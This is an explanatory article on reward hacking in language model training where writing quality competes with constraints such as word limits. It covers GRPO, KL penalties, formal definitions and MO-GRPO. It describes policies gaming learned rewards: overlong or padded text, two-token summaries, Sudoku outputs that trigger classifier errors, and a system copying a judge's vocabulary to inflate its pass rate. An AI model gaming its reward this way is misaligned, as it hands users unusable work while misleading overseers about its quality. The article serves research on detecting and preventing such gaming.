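# Reward hacking when text quality and constraints compete

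## How a language model is trained to write within limits

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which training raises a system's score while its performance on the intended task gets worse. Language models that write on request are prone to it because most requests have two separate requirements. The text should be good, and it should obey constraints, which are stated limits such as a word count, a format, a required phrase or a target language. If the training score measures quality well but obedience to constraints badly, the model can learn to write text that reads well but is unusable because it breaks the constraints.

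The running example is the task of writing an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with the letter X. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it in *RLMR* to introduce a training method for creative writing that they developed at Tencent. In their illustration, a slogan that meets the constraints scores 8.9 for its writing, while one that breaks them scores 9.0.

### The policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole slogan is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of text $y$ given prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Slogans are sampled from this policy, so the same prompt can yield different ones.

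Two earlier stages shape the policy, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning then does the same on instructions paired with good answers. Both stages push up every token of the training text with equal force. Reinforcement learning adds a weight for each text, which sets the direction and strength of the push. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from an objective with only two factors. For a single prompt it comes to

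$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y),$$

the probability of each possible text times its reward, added up. The reward of a given slogan does not depend on $\theta$, so training can raise the sum only by moving probability from low-reward slogans to high-reward ones. If $R$ ignores the word limit, the word limit has no say in where the probability goes.

### A score for quality and a check for constraints

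Quality comes in degrees, and no simple program can measure it. The usual quality reward is therefore the output of a second language model that has learned from human choices. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model $r$ so that the preferred response $y_w$ scores above the rejected one $y_l$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

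Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In this formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the first text. A gap of 2 points means an 88% chance, and a gap of 0.1 means about 52%. If the slogan scores of 9.0 and 8.9 are on this scale, the reward model gives the two slogans nearly equal chances of being preferred.

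Liao and colleagues trained their reward model on 200,000 such comparisons. Their annotators considered quality, style, overall experience and adherence to the request. The reward model therefore picked up some preference for obeying limits, but its single score mixed that preference with everything else. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as a lossy compression of what people want. They say training then pushes the policy towards whatever features reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting.

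A slogan either meets a 15-word limit or breaks it, and a verifier decides which. A few lines of code can check the slogan's word count and first letter, but checking for a humorous tone requires a language model. Liao and colleagues use a language model for all constraints. They prompt Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, to turn the request into a checklist and check the text against each item. A text passes only if it satisfies every item.

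They prefer this all-or-nothing rule to partial credit because, they argue, a creative text that meets only some of its constraints is as useless as one that meets none. Partial credit would also let training trade one constraint against another. The argument is convincing for a slogan, which may have room for only 15 words. It seems weaker for a long document with a dozen requirements, where meeting eleven is plainly better than meeting two but a pass/fail signal gives both the same score.

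Language models count poorly, which matters when choosing a verifier. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human annotators. On questions that a rule can settle, such as text length or the presence of a keyword, GPT-4's verdicts alone matched the humans' 82% of the time. When hand-written rules did the checking, agreement rose to 95%.

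Programs that check constraints also make mistakes. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an email that must end with a set phrase. If the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain comparison of characters fails the email. Zhou, Lu and colleagues add a second, looser check that strips the formatting and tries dropping the first or last line. This check can wrongly pass a text that is over its word limit, because dropping a line lowers the word count.

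### One step of GRPO

Liao and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and compares each text's reward with that prediction. GRPO omits this network and instead compares the rewards of texts written for the same prompt.

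A step begins with the current policy writing a group of $G$ texts for one prompt. The reward function scores each text, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then standardises the scores, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage of text $i$. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

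Suppose the group holds four slogans. A and B have the two scores from Liao and colleagues' illustration; the other figures are hypothetical.

| Slogan | Length and first letter | Quality reward | Advantage, quality reward only | Verifier | Advantage, verifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 words, X | 8.9 | +0.88 | 1 (pass) | +1 |
| B | 19 words, X | 9.0 | +0.94 | 0 (fail) | −1 |
| C | 6 words, X | 7.0 | −0.31 | 1 (pass) | +1 |
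| D | 11 words, O | 5.1 | −1.50 | 0 (fail) | −1 |

The quality scores average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.60, so B's advantage is (9.0 − 7.5) / 1.60, or 0.94. This is the strongest upward push in the group, even though B is four words over the limit. C obeys both constraints but becomes less likely. The verifier's reward separates slogans that violate a constraint from those that don't, but it is the same for A and C, although A is much better. The obvious fix is to add the two rewards, but a slogan that violates a constraint can still score higher than one that obeys both.

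The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so even when all four slogans are bad, any that score above the group's average get a positive advantage. GRPO in its basic form also gives every token in a text the same advantage. All 19 words of slogan B get +0.94, including the four over the limit, so the signal doesn't identify where the slogan went wrong.

When all rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Liao and colleagues likewise drop groups in which every text fails the verifier, along with groups whose scores are all very high or all very low. With such a filter, the policy learns nothing from prompts whose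 constraints it never meets, which are the prompts where it most needs to improve.

The update itself is cautious. For each token, GRPO takes the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to the probability it had when the policy wrote the text, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than before, and one with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. Shao and colleagues sampled a group of 64 texts for each question. Each step changes the model only slightly, but a small preference for overlong slogans becomes a problem when it recurs in group after group, because the changes are all in the same direction and add up.

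### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A reward model is most trustworthy on texts like those its annotators compared, and a policy that moves far from its starting point will write other kinds. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for the distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over texts the current policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. In the derivation by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, the penalty amounts to subtracting $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each text's reward. At $\beta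 = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, a slogan that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model would lose about 0.09 points. GRPO leaves the rewards unchanged and adds the penalty to the objective separately from the advantages, so the advantages still compare only scores.

The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, but it does not itself enforce constraints. If the starting model exceeds word limits half the time, the penalty resists a shift towards shorter slogans as well as a shift towards longer ones.

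Recent work on mathematics often omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* all leave it out, the last two to give the policy more room to explore. These examples are weak evidence that training for writing can do without the penalty, because a rule can check the final answer in mathematics, whereas a learned quality score offers far more to exploit.

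### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They separate the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, the measurable score that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Writing $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$, they call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

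$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In the slogan task, we can define the true reward as the quality score if a slogan meets both constraints and zero otherwise, and the proxy as the quality score alone. A policy that always writes slogan A scores 8.9 on both. A policy that always writes slogan B scores 9.0 on the proxy but zero on the true reward, because B breaks at least one constraint. Training on the proxy therefore favors B by 0.1, even though the advertiser can't use it.

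Leaving something out of the proxy reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning a house with three rooms of equal value. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom cannot mislead it, even though the kitchen is missing. If the reward covers only the attic, it can mislead the robot, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an omission is safe when everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing the reward includes. Omitting a hard word limit is far from safe by this test, because breaking the limit cancels the value of everything else in the text.

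The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Nearly every usable proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, which means that harm is possible but reveals little about whether a particular training run suffered any. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to practice. They start from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The 2024 definition suits language models well because the model from before training can serve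 as the base policy.

Such comparisons need to be repeated during training. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical course in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising. Liao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for a broadly similar run, trained on the quality reward alone, in which that reward rose while accuracy on constraints fell below the original model's.

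### How researchers measure constraints and quality

No one can compute the true reward for writing, so researchers test the two demands separately. Four measures recur:

- IFEval, the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can check, word limits among them. Its strict prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the text follows every instruction. Subtracting that from 100% gives a violation rate, the share of texts that break a constraint.
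- ComplexBench, from Wen and colleagues, has 1,150 instructions that mostly combine several constraints, with 5,306 yes/no questions about the resulting texts. The score is the share of questions answered yes.
- WritingBench has 1,239 writing requests from six fields, including law, education and marketing. Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, have a language model draw up five criteria for each request, and a judge model scores the text from 1 to 10 on each. The result is the average, and the method agreed with human judgement 83% of the time.
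- A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's text to a rival text.

A model's win rate depends heavily on what it is compared with. WriteEval, Liao and colleagues' own test, compares each answer with the one human experts picked as the best from six strong models, and an untrained Qwen2.5-32B won only 3.93% of these comparisons. Arena-Write, described in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), also compares models with strong baselines, on 100 user tasks.

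The two groups of measures overlap. Some of ComplexBench's questions are about whether a text is helpful or factually right. In WritingBench, 214 requests set a length and 342 set a format, and the criteria for such requests can reward compliance, so a higher score may partly reflect better compliance. IFEval best isolates compliance with limits, so even a dull slogan of the right length gets full marks. It also has only 25 instruction types, so a model can become good at those in particular. A newer benchmark, IFBench, is harder and has 58 types. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on both IFEval and IFBench.

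## How a text can score high and still break its constraints

Training makes high-scoring texts more common, so texts that break their constraints become more common only if they score well. This can happen in three ways. The reward may omit the constraint, so that a 19-word slogan loses no points for exceeding a 15-word limit. It may include the constraint, but a high quality score can outweigh a violation. Or it may measure the constraint incorrectly, as when a flawed verifier passes a slogan that is too long.

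Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, draw a similar distinction for simulated tasks such as traffic control. They call a training reward misweighted when it contains the same aims as the true reward but values them differently. Of the nine flawed rewards they built, four were misweighted, and one of these led to a drop in the true reward. The other five dropped an aim, replaced it with a rough substitute or measured it in only part of the system, and four of these led to a drop. Nine cases are too few to show that bad weights are usually harmless. They also report that in one of the apparently harmless cases, an Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

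### Constraints that the reward leaves out

A constraint left out of the reward is most likely to be broken when breaking it raises the reward. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, an agent set social-distancing rules during an epidemic. Its reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger agents learned to impose restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which helped both health and the economy but was politically costly. Word limits are similar, because extra words leave room for details that raise a text's quality score. Compliance fell in Liao and colleagues' quality-only run, which fits this pattern.

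Some of the earliest worked examples for text come from Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They used small, specialised models, and each reward was a model trained on examples labelled by people or, in some cases, by the experimenters. One task was to summarise a cluster of news articles using only claims that every article supported. The reward model was a classifier that scored whether a summary was faithful to an article. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, so it had no training on shorter ones. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long, which left little room to contradict an article but made them useless as summaries.

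A German–English translation model had a milder version of the problem. Its reward was BLEURT, a learned metric of translation quality, and training raised the average score from 63.9 to 65.5. As training went on, the translations also became more repetitive, which BLEURT did not penalise. For long source sentences, translations scored 42.7 on average when over 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats, and 42.3 when under 20% were. BLEURT's own training data contained few long or repetitive translations.

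Pang and colleagues also used Sudoku to study rewards that covered the constraint but contained a small error. A program can check whether a Sudoku grid obeys the rules. The model was given the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. A classifier trained on valid and invalid grids supplied the reward, and each version of its training data had a different flaw.

| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
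|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids out of a million examples carried the label "valid", and only these ended in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% of the outputs without such a repeat |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the version with mislabelled grids, about 85% of outputs soon ended in 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8. A model that had only imitated the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The classifier very rarely erred on its test data, but reinforcement learning made the outputs that triggered its errors common. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

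The same thing happened with real annotations. Experts marked the errors in a set of Chinese–English translations, and a scorer learned from these annotations to judge each token. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free. During the translation model's training, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 23.1 for the starting model to at most 21.0 for the trained versions.

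These experiments show that such failures can happen, and Pang and colleagues claim no more than that. In the Sudoku runs, they set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to the strength that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. In the German–English task, though, repetition remained a problem even under a strong penalty.

### Length bias in reward models

Word limits are especially likely to be broken when the reward omits them, because a quality reward can itself favour longer texts. In the original study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of request (general questions, technical questions and dialogue). Outputs grew longer for all three, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 for the general questions.

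To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain remained for the general questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for the technical questions. The rest came from longer outputs. They traced most of this length effect to the reward model. When they rebalanced the comparisons for the general questions so that length no longer favoured either answer, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

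Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length, set above the starting model's average. Language models used in place of human judges preferred the results to the starting model's outputs 56% of the time for general questions and 64% for dialogue. Training with the learned reward had given 58% and 63%. Length alone doesn't explain these results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the trained model wrote more descriptive text instead.

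Some newer reward models penalise length instead of rewarding it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, penalised them. Some of these newer models ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

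Current reward models can still push texts past word limits. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B on chat requests with GRPO, using one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The average length of its answers on a chat benchmark doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The results of the two studies may differ because padding a finished calculation adds nothing, while a longer reply to an open question can cover more ground. If so, developers have to check, on the kind of text the policy will write, whether the reward model favours length, which can push texts over a maximum, or brevity, which can push them under a minimum.

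### When quality outweighs the constraint

The simplest repair for an omitted constraint is to add it to the reward with a weight:

$$r = q + w\,c.$$

Here $q$ is the quality reward, $c$ is 1 if the text meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is a weight set before training. Compare a compliant text of quality $q_o$ with a violating text of quality $q_v$. The violating text scores higher when $q_v > q_o + w$, or

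$$q_v - q_o > w.$$

The weight is therefore a break-even price. Breaking the constraint pays whenever it gains more than $w$ in quality.

In the slogan example, the 19-word slogan scored 9.0 and the good nine-word slogan scored 8.9, so any weight above 0.1 puts the nine-word slogan ahead. The dull six-word slogan scored only 7.0 and needs a weight above 2 to beat the 19-word one. So the required weight depends on how well the policy can already write within the limit, which varies between prompts and changes during training.

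GRPO makes the requirement stricter, because it compares each text with the average of its group. At $w = 2$ the four slogans in the earlier example score 10.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 5.1, with an average of 8.5. The 19-word slogan now only ties with the dull one, but at 9.0 it is still above average and becomes more likely. Write $\bar q$ for the group's average quality and $p$ for the share of its texts that comply. The group's average reward is $\bar q + wp$, so a violating text becomes more likely whenever

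$$q_v - \bar q > w\,p.$$

The 19-word slogan scores 1.5 points above the average quality and half the group complies, so the weight must exceed 3 before training pushes that slogan down. If only one text in eight complied and the quality margin stayed at 1.5, the weight would have to exceed 12. If none complied, no weight would push the slogan down. So a fixed weight is weakest on the prompts where the policy most often breaks the constraint.

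A pass/fail check also charges the same price for a small violation as for a large one. Suppose a request sets a limit of 100 words for a product description, and longer versions score better (the figures are hypothetical):

| Length | Quality | Reward at $w = 0.1$ | Reward at $w = 0.2$ | Reward at $w = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 120 words | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
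| 160 words | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At a weight of 0.2, a text that exceeds the limit by 20 words scores lower than a compliant one, but a text that exceeds it by 60 words scores higher. A weight can thus deter small violations and still be too low to prevent large ones. The weight has to exceed the largest quality gain from any violation the policy can produce, which here is 0.22.

If quality scores run from 0 to 1, any weight above 1 on the constraints ranks every compliant text above every violating one. A learned reward model usually has no upper limit on its scores, so no fixed weight gives the same guarantee.

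With a very large weight on compliance, the training signal comes mostly from compliance and only weakly from the writing. In the slogan group, the advantages of the two compliant slogans differ by 1.19 when only quality counts, but by 0.34 at a weight of 10, even though one slogan is far better than the other.

Experiments with length penalties show how this can go wrong. Li and colleagues added a weighted brevity score to the task reward. At every weight they tried, answers quickly became shorter and task performance collapsed. They attribute this to compensation, in which a high score on one term of a sum makes up for a low score on the other. A short, poor answer can then score higher than a longer good one, which is the reverse of the overlong slogan. Singhal and colleagues also tried an additive length penalty, and in two of their three settings the reward failed to rise. In the third,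 dialogue, outputs averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but simulated judges preferred them to outputs from ordinary training only 44% of the time. Both experiments discouraged length in general and set no limit for individual requests, so they are only indirect evidence about word limits.

### Do weighted sums miss balanced texts?

A more theoretical objection to weighted sums is that they can favour extreme results over balanced ones at every possible weight. Suppose requests come with ten requirements each, and compliance is the share that a text meets. Three policies each write one kind of text:

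- Policy A writes texts with quality 0.9 and compliance 0.2.
- Policy B writes texts with quality 0.5 and compliance 0.5.
- Policy C writes texts with quality 0.2 and compliance 0.9.

Their rewards are $0.9 + 0.2w$, $0.5 + 0.5w$ and $0.2 + 0.9w$. A beats B at every weight below 1.33, and C beats B at every weight above 0.75. These ranges overlap, so B never comes first. At $w = 1$, for example, A and C both score 1.1 and B scores 1.0.

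The standard reply is that a policy can be random. One that writes like A half the time and like C the other half averages 0.55 on quality and 0.55 on compliance, which beats B on both. A policy's expected reward is an average over the texts it writes, so mixing two policies mixes their averages in the same proportions. Skalse and colleagues rely on the same linearity in their proof about randomised policies. On this view, it is reasonable that maximising the weighted sum doesn't select B, because a better policy exists.

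The reply is correct about averages, but the person who made the request receives only one text. Half of the mixture's texts are well written but meet few of the requirements, and the other half are compliant but dull. Suppose a text's value to this person is its quality multiplied by its compliance. B's texts are then worth 0.25 each, while those of A and C are worth 0.18, so the mixture also averages 0.18. The objection therefore holds when the same text must be both well written and compliant. Changing the weight doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from adding the two scores.

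This objection matters for long lists of requirements with partial credit. It does not apply to a single pass/fail constraint, because there is no middle level of compliance to miss and a large enough weight on the constraint ranks the best compliant text first.

When researchers report average quality and average compliance separately, the mixture can look better than B. Reporting the share of texts that meet a set standard on both would show the difference.

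### Reward hacking or a legitimate trade-off

Researchers differ on whether sacrificing one aim for another counts as reward hacking. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for "optimizing only one of the objectives at the cost of the others". Its leading example is a translation model that earns a high score for easily readable Japanese by writing in English. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) says that rewards balancing several objectives are hard to design because agents are prone to reward hacking. Pang and colleagues avoid the term because it also covers tampering with the machinery that computes the reward. They instead use "reward gaming" for cases where rewards climb while outputs are poor and show undesirable patterns.

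Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking requires a true reward that differs from the training reward. If a designer regards a word limit as a mild preference and gives it a small weight, the two rewards are the same. A policy that exceeds the limit to improve the writing is then optimizing the intended reward, so this doesn't count as reward hacking, even if the result looks one-sided.

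The harder case is a designer who cares about the limit but chose the weight badly. The policy followed its reward, so one can reasonably call the mistake the designer's, but the formal definition can still count the reward as hackable. In Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot, suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's reward gives 1 for each. The reward then ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same equal weights would do no harm, because they would rank these two options correctly.

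The term "reward hacking" seems most useful when reserved for results that are worse by a standard independent of the training reward. If it covered every one-sided result, it would include policies that gave their designers exactly what they wanted.

The most direct way to tell reward hacking from a legitimate trade-off is to state, before training, how much quality would justify a violation. No amount justifies breaking a hard limit, such as the slogan's, so a policy that breaks one has not made a legitimate trade. Without such a statement, a designer can always decide afterwards that a disappointing result was a trade-off, or that an acceptable one was hacking.

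When the limit is soft, a violation should be judged by whether it actually improved the text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising training score combined with a falling independent assessment as a warning sign, but notes that it misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score while quality stays the same. In his example, a system that automatically revised its own prompts made a revision that raised a judge's pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

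Ichihara and colleagues' results show why the independent assessment is needed. They used ordinary GRPO to train two small models to translate into Japanese, and both gained on the readability score but lost on the accuracy score. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the training, then compared each trained model's translations with those of its untrained version. It chose the trained model's translations 66.0% of the time for one model and 35.6% for the other. On the training scores alone, both runs look like the same failure, but only the second made the translations worse according to GPT-4o-mini.

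Another test is whether a different policy gets the same quality without the sacrifice. Li and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to raise Qwen3-4B's score on a chat benchmark from 66.6 to 85.8, while its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. A variant that scaled down the reward for long answers reached 85.9 with 1,377 tokens. Most of the extra length was therefore unnecessary for the higher score, which counts against calling it a trade-off.

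Retraining with a higher weight on the constraint can also help locate the fault. If violations fall, quality was probably outweighing the constraint. If the verifier's pass rate rises but people still find violations, the reward is mismeasuring the constraint, and a larger weight will only strengthen the wrong signal.

All of these tests depend on a judge that doesn't share the reward's errors. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4 also prefers longer answers when used as a judge. It reports that correcting one automatic benchmark for length raised its agreement with Arena, a public ranking of chat models, from 0.94 to 0.98. A policy that has learned to exceed its word limits can therefore win an uncorrected comparison for the same reason it earned a high reward. Comparing texts of similar length, as Singhal and colleagues did, removes that advantage.

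## Rewards of unequal spread, and normalising each one separately

A reward's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary within a group. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so a reward that gives every text the same score has no effect, however high that score is. If quality scores range from 5 to 9 in a group and a pass/fail check gives 0 or 1, the quality scores will usually determine which texts become more likely, even when both rewards have a weight of 1.

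### How the most variable reward dominates

Ichihara and colleagues prove a theorem about this effect. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ within a group, and $\sigma$ that of the sum of all the rewards. The correlation between $R_i$ and the GRPO advantage $A$ is then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

This follows because the advantage is the sum of the rewards, shifted and divided by $\sigma$, so its covariance with $R_i$ is the sum's covariance with $R_i$, divided by $\sigma$. The sum's covariance with $R_i$ is $\sigma_i^2$, from $R_i$ itself, plus the covariances of $R_i$ with the other rewards. Dividing the advantage's covariance with $R_i$ by $\sigma_i$ gives their correlation.

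If the rewards are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, so their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these correlations shows that the first reward accounts for 4% of the variation in the advantage and the second for 96%.

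Ichihara and colleagues note that a reward has even less influence when it is negatively correlated with the other rewards. A strong enough negative correlation can reverse that influence. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 5, a constraint score has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.3 because longer texts are better but break the length limit. The constraint's correlation with the advantage is then (1 − 1.5) / 4.80, or about −0.10. On average, GRPO makes compliant texts slightly less likely, even though the constraint has full weight in the reward. With these standard deviations, the reversal happens whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −0.2.

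A small example from the same paper shows the effect on individual texts. Three outputs each receive two rewards, and the first varies far more than the second.

| Output | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum | GRPO advantage | $R_1$ standardised | $R_2$ standardised | Sum of the standardised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.26 | −1.22 | +0.93 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
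| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +1.19 | +1.22 | −1.39 | −0.16 |

The last column uses unrounded values. The paper prints GRPO advantages of −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95, which do not follow from its rewards, so the table gives recalculated ones. Output 3 ranks first in either set. GRPO ranks the outputs in the same order as $R_1$, even though output 3 is the worst on $R_2$. Standardising each reward before adding them puts output 2 first, and only output 2 becomes more likely.

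Output 2 may not be the better text. If a point of $R_2$ is worth the same as a point of $R_1$, output 3 is better, because it gains 0.40 on one reward and loses only 0.08 on the other. Standardising assumes that the narrow range of $R_2$ is an accident of how it was measured.

### Standardising each reward before adding

The right-hand side of the table is the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO). For output $g$ and $K$ rewards, its advantage is

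$$A_g^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)},$$

with each mean and standard deviation taken over the group. A second theorem shows that uncorrelated rewards then all have the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$. For two rewards this is 0.71, whatever their original spreads. In the example with a correlation of −0.3, both rewards have a correlation of 0.59 with the advantage, so compliance no longer loses out on average.

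The method is closely related to the fixed-weight sum. With a quality reward $q$ and a constraint score $c$, MO-GRPO ranks the texts in a group as the sum

$$q + \frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_c}\,c$$

would. In effect, it chooses a new weight for every group, equal to the ratio of the two spreads. In the slogan group, quality has a standard deviation of 1.60 and the verifier's score has one of 0.5, which gives a weight of 3.2. Any weight above 3 was enough to push the 19-word slogan down, so separate standardising does push it down, but only just. Its advantage is −0.06, compared with +0.55 for a plain sum with a weight of 1. The dull six-word slogan gets +0.69.

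The weight came out just high enough by luck, because the ratio doesn't depend on how much the word limit matters to the advertiser. The method also removes any priority that a designer expressed through the size of a reward. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the factor cancels. Ichihara and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the scale of a learned reward is often arbitrary. But a designer who wants one reward to matter more has to apply the weight after standardising.

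A simulated test shows why a reward's large spread is a poor guide to its importance. A small network repeatedly chose among 50 actions, and three rewards measured each action's value with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The noisiest reward dominated GRPO even though it was the least informative. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, MO-GRPO received a reward of 1.48 per step and GRPO 1.29, but the standard deviation was about 0.25 for each over five runs, so this is weaker evidence.

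### The translation experiments

The main test was translation, where ordinary GRPO had raised readability but lowered accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues trained three open models of about 3 billion parameters: Sarashina (a Japanese model), Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They measured accuracy with BLEURT, and readability with jReadability for Japanese and TRank, a multilingual measure of difficulty, for Chinese. A lower TRank means easier text, so they used its negative as a reward.

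They also ran Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that this division is what changes the objective of such methods. Leaving out the division doesn't help with unequal spreads, though, because the division rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor.

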